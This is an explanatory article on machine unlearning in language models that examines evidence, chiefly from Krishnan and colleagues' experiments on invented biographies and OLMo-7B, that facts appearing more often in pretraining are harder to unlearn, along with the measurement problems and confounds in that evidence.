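# How often a fact appeared in pretraining and how hard it is to unlearn

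## What does it mean to make a language model unlearn a fact?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen training data, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, the target might be a private address, the text of a novel or the steps for making a pathogen more dangerous. Most methods treat every item to be removed alike. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, however, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) proposed that facts which appear often in a model's training text are harder to remove than rare ones, and their experiments supported the idea. They contrast a common fact, that Montreal is a city in Canada, with a rare one, the first author's phone number. Judging their claim requires knowing what counts as removal, and researchers use the word "unlearning" for several different things.

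### How facts get in, and why anyone wants them out

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers run it over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust its parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. They do this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Each passage stating that the capital of China is Beijing raises the probability of "Beijing" after phrases like "the capital of China is". The fact ends up spread over parameters that serve many other purposes, rather than stored as an entry in a table.

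*Facts in Stats* (2025), a study of variety in training text, describes an earlier experiment in which researchers injected fictional facts during pretraining and tracked their probabilities. The model learned each fact through many small updates, and the gains decayed unless the fact appeared again.

After pretraining, developers usually add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is much shorter and trains the model on examples such as questions with their answers. SFT mostly teaches a format and can draw out only what pretraining stored in a usable form. *Facts in Stats* also reviews controlled experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact after fine-tuning only if pretraining had shown the fact in several sentence patterns, and repeating it in one pattern was not enough.

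Privacy was the first motive for making models unlearn facts. In 2021 the chatbot Iruda revealed the exact home addresses and bank account numbers of real people. It became the first AI system to be sued under the Personal Information Protection Act, according to *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022). Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, for instance when they withdraw consent. Copyright is another motive, and the *New York Times* has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Developers may also want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. These targets differ greatly in how often they appear in the training text. A phone number may occur once or twice, while the plot of a bestselling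 novel appears in the book, reviews, encyclopaedias and fan sites.

The cleanest way to make a model unlearn a fact would be to delete the text containing it and retrain, but this is too expensive to do for every request. The retrained model still serves as the standard. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) define $p^*$ as the output distribution of a model retrained without the unwanted data, and unlearning as finding a distribution $p_u$ as close to $p^*$ as possible. The position paper *Position* (2026) proposes reserving the word "unlearning" for this sense, rather than also using it for making a model refuse a question, lowering the probability of one string or overwriting an answer with another.

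The definition is hard to apply to common facts. Suppose the unwanted data are a single encyclopaedia article about Beijing. A model retrained without that article would still name Beijing as the capital of China, because many other documents mention it. Removing the fact itself would mean counting all of those documents as unwanted data, including any that can't be found.

### The objective and the main methods

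Practical methods start from the trained model and continue training it for a short while on a modified loss. They need a forget set $D_f$, the facts or texts to remove, and a retain set $D_r$, material that must survive. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the common objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r),$$

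where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell_f$ is a loss that falls as the model forgets, $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much protection the retain set gets. In what follows $x$ is a question, $y$ its answer and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to that answer. Each method then amounts to a choice of $\ell_f$, averaged over the forget set.

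Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Minimising this drives the probability of the old answer towards zero. The gradient is small while the model is nearly certain of the answer, and the loss has no lower bound because the logarithm can fall without limit. Jang and colleagues used this method and were, to their knowledge, the first to unlearn specific token sequences in language models. They applied it to GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and found little damage to general ability in the larger ones. Later work found that plain gradient ascent tends to wreck the model if training continues.

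Gradient difference (GD) adds the retain set:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\!\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

It pushes the unwanted answers down and trains on the retained ones in the usual direction at the same time.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the current model with a frozen copy from before unlearning, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

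$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the old answer, and its updates weaken relative to gradient ascent as that probability falls. If $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, NPO's gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the first step $r = 1$ and the multiplier is 1, so the two methods begin identically. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier is about 0.18 once the answer has a tenth of its old probability.

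SimNPO drops the frozen copy and divides by the answer's length $|y|$:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right).$$

Its force depends on the answer's current per-token probability, and no longer on how far that probability has fallen. Krishnan and colleagues use a version with an added margin term, which they set to zero in their reported runs.

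Refusal training, also known as IDK, replaces the answer with a stock reply:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{IDK}} = -\log \pi_\theta(\text{“I don't know”} \mid x).$$

This raises the probability of declining, and the old answer loses ground only because the probabilities must sum to one.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the network's internal activations instead of its answers:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \left\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u} \right\rVert_2^2.$$

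Here $M_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen middle layer, $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random vector and $c$ is a scaling constant. The loss pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a meaningless direction, while a retain loss keeps those for harmless text close to their original values.

Unlearning also depends heavily on which tokens the forget loss is applied to. The model still needs the phrase "What is the capital of" for other questions, and only "Beijing" carries the fact. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, call words like those in the question structural and argue that penalising them does nothing for forgetting and risks harming the model's general language ability. Krishnan and colleagues apply the forget loss only to the answer and keep training the model normally on the wording of the question, which they report made unlearning more stable.

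### Gone, hidden or broken

After an unlearning run, a model may no longer say "Beijing" because the fact is gone from its parameters, so that it behaves as though it had never seen the fact. The fact may instead still be in the parameters, with only the route from question to answer blocked, which is called suppression. Or the run may have damaged the model so badly that it can't answer much of anything. A test that checks only whether the model gives the right answer can't distinguish these cases.

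Ren and colleagues distinguish unlearning methods meant to remove knowledge, such as gradient ascent and NPO, from those meant only to suppress it, such as refusal training and RMU. They read the evidence as showing that the first group mostly suppresses knowledge too. The most telling result they review comes from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Researchers compared a model's internal activations for questions it had unlearned, questions it had kept and questions it had never seen. If the unlearned facts were gone, the activations for the unlearned and never-seen questions should have been similar. Instead, those for kept and never-seen questions stayed close together while those for unlearned questions moved far away, which suggests that the network still recognised the unlearned questions and had learned to respond to them differently. When the researchers placed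 an unlearned question next to an ordinary one, the model began to fail on the ordinary one too.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning for security purposes, adds a stage between hiding a fact and removing it, in which the model's internal trace of the fact is weaker but partly survives. It classes most gradient-based methods as suppressing behaviour and treats true forgetting as an unsolved problem. So in most experiments, "harder to unlearn" has to mean harder to suppress.

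A model damaged by unlearning can look as if it has successfully forgotten. Fan and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology after unlearning. The model scored 28% after NPO and 27% after RMU, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the NPO version scored 46% and the RMU version 60%. When asked one of the biology questions without having to pick a letter, the NPO model repeated a single meaningless string, and the RMU model produced a sentence that made no sense. NPO had lowered the scores of all four options together, whereas RMU had mostly reshuffled them. When Krishnan and colleagues tuned their methods on OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, collapse was more frequent than effective forgetting. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the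 Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, conclude from six methods and three models that unlearning tends to be either incomplete or destructive, with a narrow and unstable region between.

### One capital, several tests

Unlearning studies usually score free-form answers with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's output. They often use its recall version, which doesn't penalize extra words. For the question "What is the capital of China?", the output "The capital is Beijing" scores 1, but so does the wrong answer "It used to be Beijing, now it is Shanghai". "Peking" scores 0, although it is the same city. Zhang and colleagues found such misjudgements frequent enough that they dropped the metric and had another language model grade the answers.

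A second kind of test skips the generated text and reads off probabilities. One common measure, which Ren and colleagues define, averages the probability of each token $y_t$ of the correct answer:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Krishnan and colleagues used a different probability test. Their prompt gives ten example questions with proposed answers, each marked true or false. One example, marked false, is that pizza comes from France. The prompt ends with the question about China's capital, the proposed answer Beijing, and a blank for the label. The score compares the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" in the blank.

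After unlearning, a model might answer the exact question from the forget set with "Shanghai", which scores 0 on ROUGE-L. It might still answer "Beijing" to a paraphrase such as "Which city is China's capital?", because training made that answer less likely after only one wording. It might also put nearly all its probability on "True" in the true/false prompt. The model would then have forgotten the fact by the first test but not by the other two. This example is invented, but tests also disagreed in the OLMo-7B runs on capitals that occur often in the training text. The true/false score stayed at 99% or more even where answers to paraphrased questions had got worse.

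The true/false test pairs the question with the right answer, so a model biased towards "True" would pass even if it didn't recognise the fact. Testing a wrong answer, such as Shanghai, as well as Beijing would separate recognition from that bias. Even so, a high true/false score after a failed free answer is a reason to suspect that the fact was suppressed rather than removed, and a study that reports only free answers to the original question will overstate how well unlearning worked.

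### Exposure count, popularity and redundancy

The exposure count, or frequency, of a fact is the number of times it appeared in the pretraining text. Nobody can count this directly in trillions of words, so researchers use different proxies. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, count documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. When they checked a sample of 300 by hand, 33% of the documents had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had something relevant. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) requires the subject and answer to appear in the same sentence. Krishnan and colleagues count how often the two appear within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma, the training text of OLMo-7B. By that count, China and Beijing appear together about 28 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad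 44,341 times.

When a model's training text is not public, as with most commercial models, researchers use popularity to approximate how often a fact appeared in it. They often measure popularity by Wikipedia page views. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which tests recall of capitals, instead scores how common each country's name is in a mixture of web, Wikipedia and news text, so that it can compare open and closed models. Some evidence supports such approximations. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the same quiz questions by document count in five different corpora, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. But a name can be common even if a particular fact about it is rare. The same researchers found that when a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, counts of either name alone no longer predicted accuracy.

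*MemoReason* (2026) studies a different task, measuring how much worse a model answers questions about a document when invented names replace the real ones. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, the average frequency of the real names did not clearly predict the size of that drop (correlation −0.10, with an interval that includes zero). Exposure may still matter for this task, but name frequency did not capture its effect.

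Redundancy means that the training text states the same fact in many wordings, or that the model stores it in several places. A legal notice copied onto ten thousand websites has a high exposure count but almost no redundancy, while a football result that ten thousand people describe in their own words is high in both. Exposure and redundancy usually rise together, and can do so even in designed experiments. Krishnan and colleagues used freshly sampled wordings for the additional appearances of their frequent invented biographies, so their result doesn't show which of the two mattered. An entity can also appear under several names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts separately how often an entity appears under any name and how often each name for it appears. In Pythia-12B, a model with public training text, both counts were associated with better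 answers, the entity's total more strongly.

### What repetition does for learning

The evidence that models learn often-repeated facts better is much older and stronger than any evidence about removing facts. Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM models on quiz questions from TriviaQA. The largest model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% correctly when about 10 training documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

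Questions about rare facts might just be harder, so the researchers also tested people. Human annotators who were given the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models. The researchers then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had had few. For the sampled questions, the second model is close to $p^*$, the ideal that unlearning methods imitate. Deleting the documents before training therefore does remove common facts, and the difficulty Krishnan and colleagues describe comes from changing a model after it has been trained.

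Accuracy also improved with model size, but slowly. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, it rose linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. If that trend continued, a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match human performance, though the figure in the paper's introduction is a quadrillion, a thousand times smaller. Such a long extrapolation is a poor forecast, but it shows how large the disadvantage of rare facts was in 2022.

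Later studies have mostly made these findings more precise. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how well 38 models recalled over 8,900 scholarly references. Recall followed an S-shaped curve in a combination of model size and how well the training data covered the topic, and these two factors together explained 60% of the variance across 16 models from four families. In *NanoKnow* (2026), the small open model nanochat was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers had 51 or more supporting documents in its training text as on those with 1 to 5. Krishnan and colleagues' group of *rare* capitals has a median of 4,897 co-occurrences, which is far more than 51, though a co-occurrence is a looser measure than a checked document. "Frequent" in one study therefore can't be compared directly with "frequent" in another.

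*LMEnt* (2025) tracks mentions of entities instead of matching strings, and follows which facts a model gains and loses during pretraining. Frequency alone did not explain the gains or the losses. The timing of a fact's first appearance and the form of the names used may also have mattered. An unlearning experiment that sorts facts by exposure count therefore also sorts them, to some unknown degree, by when the model saw them and under what names.

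## Are facts seen more often harder to unlearn when the count is known?

### Early signs in memorised text

Researchers noticed that some training text is harder to remove than the rest before anyone compared that difficulty with an exposure count. Jang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo ten times, each time on a single passage, and the model took longer to forget some passages than others. They then unlearned passages from eight sources, running ten epochs (passes over the forget set) for each source. To compute their main measure, extraction likelihood, they cut a passage at many different points, had the model continue from each one, and checked how many ten-token strings in the continuation also occurred in the real text. Extraction likelihood fell from 60% to 12% for passages from FreeLaw, a collection of legal documents, and to below 1% for the other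 seven sources. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell by 0.4 points after the model forgot Enron emails and by 4.5 points after it forgot patent descriptions.

The researchers noted that removing structured text, such as lists of email addresses, seemed to do less damage than removing ordinary prose, and they left the causes to future work. They also found that, before any unlearning, the OPT models, whose developers had removed duplicates from the training text, recited the target passages much less readily than GPT-Neo. At 2.7 billion parameters, the extraction likelihood was 26% for OPT and 70% for GPT-Neo. Repetition may explain part of this gap, but the two training corpora also differed in other ways.

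Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) show in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* that the average over a forget set can hide large differences between passages. They measured memorisation as the share of a passage's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. GPT-Neo scores about 33% on text it has never seen, so they ran gradient ascent on 32 easily extracted passages until the average fell to that level. This met the usual criterion for forgetting, but five of the passages still scored above 60% and eight had dropped below 10%. They then tried updating only on the passages that remained most memorised. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, with forget sets of 16 passages, this reduced the average number of passages scoring outside the 15–60% range from 7.0 to 0.8.

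Neither study had counts of how often its passages occurred in training. Nor did Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), who worked with image classifiers in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. They found that most unlearning methods did worse on images the classifier had memorised more strongly, but memorisation as they define it is closer to rarity than to frequency. An image's score is the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on it, minus the same probability after training without it. A mislabelled or very odd picture scores high, because a model can match its label only by having seen it. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero, because a model can learn to label it from thousands of other cat pictures. By this definition, a single document stating that Beijing is the capital of China is hardly memorised, because many other documents contain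 the same fact.

One of their less prominent results is closer to the frequency claim. After several of the methods had run, the classifier still labelled the least memorised images correctly, because it could infer their labels from what else it had learned. This is the right outcome by the retraining standard, but a failure if the goal is to remove the knowledge itself. Krishnan and colleagues cite both 2024 studies and ask what happens to facts that a model has seen often without necessarily memorising any text word for word.

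### Ten thousand invented people

Krishnan and colleagues' first experiment uses invented facts, so that fame and other things that correlate with high exposure don't affect the comparison. For each of 10,000 people, they randomly drew a name, birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, along with a pronoun. They then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, using 50 sentence patterns that ChatGPT had written for each kind of fact. One of these people, Sandra Denise Wise, studied biology at Hendrix College and worked for Westlake. They also wrote six questions about each person, such as which company the person worked for.

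The researchers then split the people into four groups. Half of the people formed the retain set, and the rest were divided about equally into a repeated group, an unrepeated group and a group for measuring collateral damage. Biographies of the repeated group appeared ten times as often as the others. The models trained on all the biographies but only on questions about the retain set, so they learned how to answer questions without training on any about the people to be unlearned later.

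Four GPT-2-style models, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, were trained from scratch on this material for 100 epochs. After training, they completed biographies almost perfectly and answered about 80% of unseen questions correctly. They learned the repeated group faster, but the other groups had nearly caught up by the end, so question accuracy before unlearning was similar for the two groups that mattered.

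The researchers unlearned one fact type at a time, such as the employer, for either the repeated or the unrepeated group. They trained only on questions and answers for 20 epochs, including questions about the retain set to protect that knowledge, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They then asked the models the questions and, in a separate test, scored how they completed biographies in freshly sampled wording that stopped just before the employer's name. The facts were random, so a model never trained on these people would fail both tests apart from lucky guesses.

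In the 20-million-parameter model, question accuracy on employers fell below 20% for both groups, so testing with questions alone would have shown no effect of repetition. But on biography completion, accuracy stayed about 20 points higher for the repeated group than for the unrepeated one. Krishnan and colleagues report very similar results for the other fact types and model sizes, and for SimNPO as well as gradient ascent. Unlearning also reduced accuracy on people it didn't target, by 25% on questions but only 10% on biography completion, while accuracy on the retain set stayed above 99%.

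Refusal training was the exception. Completion accuracy never fell below 98% for either group, so the method removed too little to show a difference between them. According to the researchers, the model memorised "I don't know" as the reply to these questions because the phrase had never occurred in the invented training text. Refusal training also doesn't directly make the old answer less likely, which may have been enough to leave the biographies untouched.

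Because the facts to repeat were chosen at random, repetition itself, or something that came with it, left more of a fact intact. But training ran for 100 epochs, so the model saw even the unrepeated biographies roughly a hundred times or more. The experiment therefore compares heavy exposure with ten times as much, and doesn't test facts seen only once or twice. The extra copies also varied in wording, a separate factor that other experiments have isolated. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that facts are also harder to unlearn when they share a passage with facts the model should keep.

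### The gap between tests widens in larger models

Krishnan and colleagues also compared the four model sizes, averaging over four fact types. With gradient ascent, the larger models lost the answers to the target questions but kept more of the matching biographies, so the gap between the two test results grew with model size. The trend was the same with SimNPO. Models of every size kept more of the repeated group than of the unrepeated one.

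Krishnan and colleagues found that larger models looked worse at unlearning, which seems to contradict Jang and colleagues' conclusion that large models are strong unlearners. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo needed about 17 epochs to forget 32 passages, while the 2.7-billion-parameter version needed 11 and suffered much less damage. But they tested forgetting on the passages they had unlearned, whereas Krishnan and colleagues tested the same facts in a form the unlearning had not used. Both findings can be true if a larger model is better able to change its response to one kind of prompt without losing the underlying knowledge.

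The training settings weaken the evidence on size, though. The two smaller models used a learning rate of 0.0002 and a retain loss weight of 20, while the two larger ones used a learning rate of 0.00008 and a weight of 25. The larger models therefore took smaller steps and had stronger protection, which alone could have preserved more of the biographies. Different sizes need different settings, so this isn't an error, but it leaves open how much of the trend comes from size. All four models also trained on the same text, so the trend concerns a model's capacity with the amount of training data held fixed.

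### Capitals, authors and trivia in OLMo-7B

For real facts, the researchers chose OLMo-7B because it was capable enough for damage from unlearning to show and they could search its training text, according to *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025), a post by Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo.

Krishnan and colleagues counted with infini-gram, a search engine for very large bodies of text described in *Infini-gram* (2024). It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another, so the program can count them by finding where the block starts and ends. The index takes seven bytes per token, or about 18 terabytes for the 2.6 trillion tokens of Dolma v1.7, the corpus used to train OLMo-7B. For a pair of names, the program looks for places where both occur within a set distance, which they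 fixed at 200 tokens.

*Counting Clues* (2025), which used the same tool to study medical diagnosis, reports that the count for a pair is an estimate if either term occurs more than 500,000 times. "China" and "Beijing" certainly do, so the count of 27,999,929 for that pair is probably an estimate, though it looks exact. Even a twofold error would hardly matter here, because the counts of the groups in the experiment differ by much more than that.

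Krishnan and colleagues used three sets of facts. One asked for the capitals of countries and territories, and another asked who wrote particular books. The third came from ZSRE, a benchmark of questions drawn from Wikipedia on many subjects, included as a less controlled but more realistic case. They divided each set by count into three equal groups, then unlearned facts from either the common or the rare group and used the middle group as the retain set. Each forget set held the 100 most frequent facts of its group, although there are too few countries for the capitals to have filled that quota. The median counts they give for the groups are below, with the ratio calculated from them.

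| Set of facts | Rare group | Middle group (retained) | Common group | Common ÷ rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 202,202 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| ZSRE questions | 226 | 1,940 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Book authors | 124 | 7,436 | 21,362 | 172 |

Because the researchers took the most frequent facts in each group, even the rare ones had appeared fairly often. Every rare book title occurred with its author at least 101 times, and every rare ZSRE pair at least 210 times. Only the capitals include pairs that hardly ever occur together, with a lowest count of one. The experiments did not test facts like a phone number that occurs twice in the training text, which is the kind of fact a privacy request would concern.

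After unlearning, the researchers asked the model reworded questions and gave it the true/false test, in which it judges a proposed answer. They measured damage to its general ability with general questions and shortened versions of two standard benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag (a sentence-completion test). They mainly found that, for the same loss of general ability, scores on reworded questions fell less for common facts than for rare ones. Where those scores did fall for common facts, the true/false score stayed at 99% or more of its starting value. The paper plots the scores as shares of their starting values and has no table of final results, so it gives no single figure for the gap between common and rare facts.

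The main text states that scores on rare facts fell further on both tests in every experiment. The captions of the individual plots are more cautiously worded. The table below lists the tests on which the captions report that the model forgot rare facts more readily.

| Method | Capitals | ZSRE questions | Book authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | both tests | both tests | reworded questions only |
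| SimNPO | both tests | both tests | neither claimed |
| Refusal training | both tests | both tests | true/false test only |

The effect is consistent for capitals and ZSRE questions but patchy for books. This may be because the common and rare groups are closest in count for books, with a ratio of 172. Absolute counts could matter too, since the median for common books, 21,362, falls within the range for rare capitals, 1 to 44,341. If a fact becomes hard to unlearn only after appearing hundreds of thousands of times in pretraining, most of the common books appeared too rarely to show the effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares only two forget sets for each kind of fact. Measuring how difficulty rises with the count would take many more groups.

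In OLMo, unlike in the small models, refusal training produced a gap between rare and common facts on capitals and ZSRE questions. This fits the researchers' explanation for the missing gap in the small models, since OLMo's training text must have included "I don't know" many times. But the tests also changed, from completing a biography to answering a reworded question and judging a proposed answer, and that could explain the difference.

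Whether two runs lose the same amount of general ability depends on how ability is measured. Accuracy on questions asked without examples dropped in every run, and by more than accuracy on questions with a few worked examples. Scores on shortened versions of MMLU and HellaSwag didn't fall at all, even in refusal-training runs that considerably harmed ordinary question answering. A comparison using only these two benchmarks would have found no damage from either forget set, so the researchers tuned their settings on questions the model had to answer in its own words.

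### What a co-occurrence count measures

A co-occurrence count records how often two terms appear near each other, not how often a text states the fact that connects them. The ZSRE pair with the highest count, about nine million, answers the question of who Jesus's mother was. Much of that text must mention Jesus and Mary without saying how they were related, and some of it will be about Mary Magdalene. Brewing and beer occur together seven million times, but few of those passages are likely to explain what brewing produces. Krishnan and colleagues count co-occurrences within 200 tokens, which is stricter than counting them within whole documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did. But Kandpal and colleagues also checked a sample by hand, and Krishnan and colleagues report no such check.

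The count can also be far too low. The rare group of books includes "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice", which occurs near Shakespeare's name only 128 times. Hardly anyone writes the full title, and a count for "Othello" and "Shakespeare" would be many times larger, so this supposedly rare fact appeared very often in OLMo's pretraining data. Spelling can also lower the count. Colombia and Bogotá have a count of about 489,000, almost the same as Fiji and Suva, though Colombia has more than fifty times as many people as Fiji. If the search used the accented spelling, it would have missed every text that spells the name "Bogota".

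Errors of this kind probably bias the results against the researchers' conclusion. A famous fact misfiled as rare should be as hard to unlearn as other famous facts, making the rare group look harder to forget and shrinking the gap. Book titles vary in wording more than country names do, so misfiling may partly explain why the result was weakest for books. Misfiling is unlikely to have created the gap for capitals, where each name is short and standard and the medians differ by a factor of 357.

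### What else separates common facts from rare ones

The common capitals belong to countries such as China, France and Israel, and the rare group includes Aruba, Kiribati and the Cayman Islands. OLMo's pretraining data contains more statements of China's capital than of Kiribati's, but it also contains far more text about Beijing in general, including its government, history and Olympic Games. Any of that text might help the model recover the answer after unlearning. In all three sets of real facts, the facts that appear more often are also about more famous subjects, and only the invented biographies separate count from fame.

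The same difficulty affects studies that use popularity when nobody can count the training text. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) used citation counts as a proxy for exposure. After unlearning with a form of SimNPO, forgetting spread more readily from one set of test material about a paper to a second set if the paper had few citations. The researchers take this as a sign that highly cited papers leave a broader imprint on the training text. But a citation count reflects both how often people repeat a claim and how much surrounding literature discusses it.

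In ZSRE, the groups also differ in the kind of answer. Several of the most common questions ask which continent a country is in, and their answers include Africa twice and North America once. Others have everyday words such as "beer" and "news" as answers. The answers in the rare group are names such as Konami, Namco and FreeBSD. A model that had lost the fact about Libya could still guess "Africa" from the short list of continents, but it would have no such list for the publisher of an old video game. Capitals avoid this problem because every question has the same form and every answer is a city, so they are the strongest of the three real-world tests.

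The retain set may add a further imbalance. For books, the middle group's median count is about a third of the common group's but 60 times the rare group's. The middle group is also closer to the common one for capitals, but much closer to the rare one for ZSRE. If protecting some facts makes it harder to remove others that the model learned to a similar degree, the retain set protected common books and capitals more than rare ones, which would have exaggerated the effect of frequency. For ZSRE, it would have understated it. Nobody tested whether this happens. The model still forgot rare ZSRE facts more readily on both tests, so this bias can't explain that result, but it may have enlarged the gap for capitals.

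Starting confidence is harder to treat as a confounding factor because it is part of the explanation Krishnan and colleagues propose. They expected repetition to strengthen the model's "belief" in a fact and so make it harder to shift. The two groups of invented people began with similar question accuracy, but a model that puts 60% of its probability on the right employer can score the same as one that puts 99.9% on it. The paper reports accuracy rather than these probabilities, and dividing the OLMo scores by their starting values hides any difference in where the groups began. It is therefore unclear whether a high exposure count makes a fact harder to unlearn other than by raising the model's confidence in it. Testing this would require unlearning facts that a model holds with equal confidence but that appeared at different rates in its training data.

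Krishnan and colleagues are also inconsistent about which version of OLMo they used. They describe it as the pretrained checkpoint in the main text, but a footnote names OLMo-7B-0724-SFT, and they explain in an appendix that the questions follow a chat format because the model had gone through supervised fine-tuning. They counted exposures only in the pretraining data, Dolma, and ignored the fine-tuning data, Tulu, because the Dolma counts are so much larger. Tulu would add little to the totals, but the model was trained on it last, and it contains questions with answers, the same form as the tests. If it includes questions about capitals, they probably favour well-known countries, which would have given the model extra training on the common group.

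The stage at which a model learned something seems to affect unlearning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested this in models that process images as well as text. In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, knowledge added by fine-tuning collapsed within the first epoch of unlearning, while knowledge from pretraining decayed much more slowly. Pretraining repeats facts more often, but it also ties them to much other knowledge, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the count either. In OLMo, the rare and the common facts both came mainly from pretraining, so the stage of learning doesn't explain the gap between them. The effect of stage is still a reason for caution about benchmarks such as TOFU, whose invented facts are learned through fine-tuning and may be easier to remove than anything the model learned in pretraining.

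## Do famous facts resist unlearning when the training text cannot be counted?

Krishnan and colleagues counted exposures in OLMo's public training text. The developers of Llama and Gemma don't release theirs, so researchers studying those models have to use a fact's popularity in place of a count. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) introduced UNLamb, a benchmark that ranks 11,600 questions by Wikipedia page views. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026), by the same group, introduced DUET, which ranks 28,600 questions by Wikipedia links and compares a pretrained model with an SFT model. An earlier version of that paper, *The Dual Nature of Unlearning*, called the benchmark DUAL.

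The researchers conclude from both benchmarks that popular facts are harder to remove than rare ones, but the results in their tables are more mixed. "Harder" can mean that a fact survives unlearning, or that removing it damages more of the model's other knowledge. In the same run, popular facts can be harder to remove by one of these measures and easier by the other.

### How well popularity matches exposure

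OLMo makes it possible to check popularity against real counts. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two newer OLMo models. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five kinds (people, places, organisations, artworks and products), then kept the 200 that occur least often and the 200 that occur most often. The Spearman correlation between page views and counts, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.755. It was 0.408 among the popular entities but only 0.101 among the rare ones, and it was slightly negative for rare places.

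Leaving out the middle of each sample probably raised the overall figure, while looking only within a narrow band lowered the other two. Page views can therefore separate famous entities from obscure ones but can hardly rank the obscure ones. That is enough for a benchmark like UNLamb, which compares the two extremes, but not for showing how unlearning difficulty changes from one rare fact to the next.

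The models' judgments of popularity also follow the counts. When Mozafari and colleagues asked the models which of two entities was more popular, the resulting ranking correlated with the counts at 0.737 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.795 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Among rare entities, the correlations fell to about 0.3, still higher than those for page views. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares page views with the probability that a model gives to an entity's name. The correlation averaged 0.70 across 22 models but ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, so page views match some models' probabilities much better than others'.

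The bigger problem is that these measures describe entities, while unlearning removes facts. UNLamb uses the average monthly page views of a question's subject, so an obscure detail about a famous film counts as popular. DUET adds the number of sitelinks for the subject and the answer. Sitelinks are the links from an entity's Wikidata entry to the Wikipedia pages about it in different languages. The fact that Cayenne is in France scores 2,445, slightly more than the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, at 2,435. The Polish fact must appear in far more texts, but France has so many sitelinks that almost any fact about a French town gets a high score.

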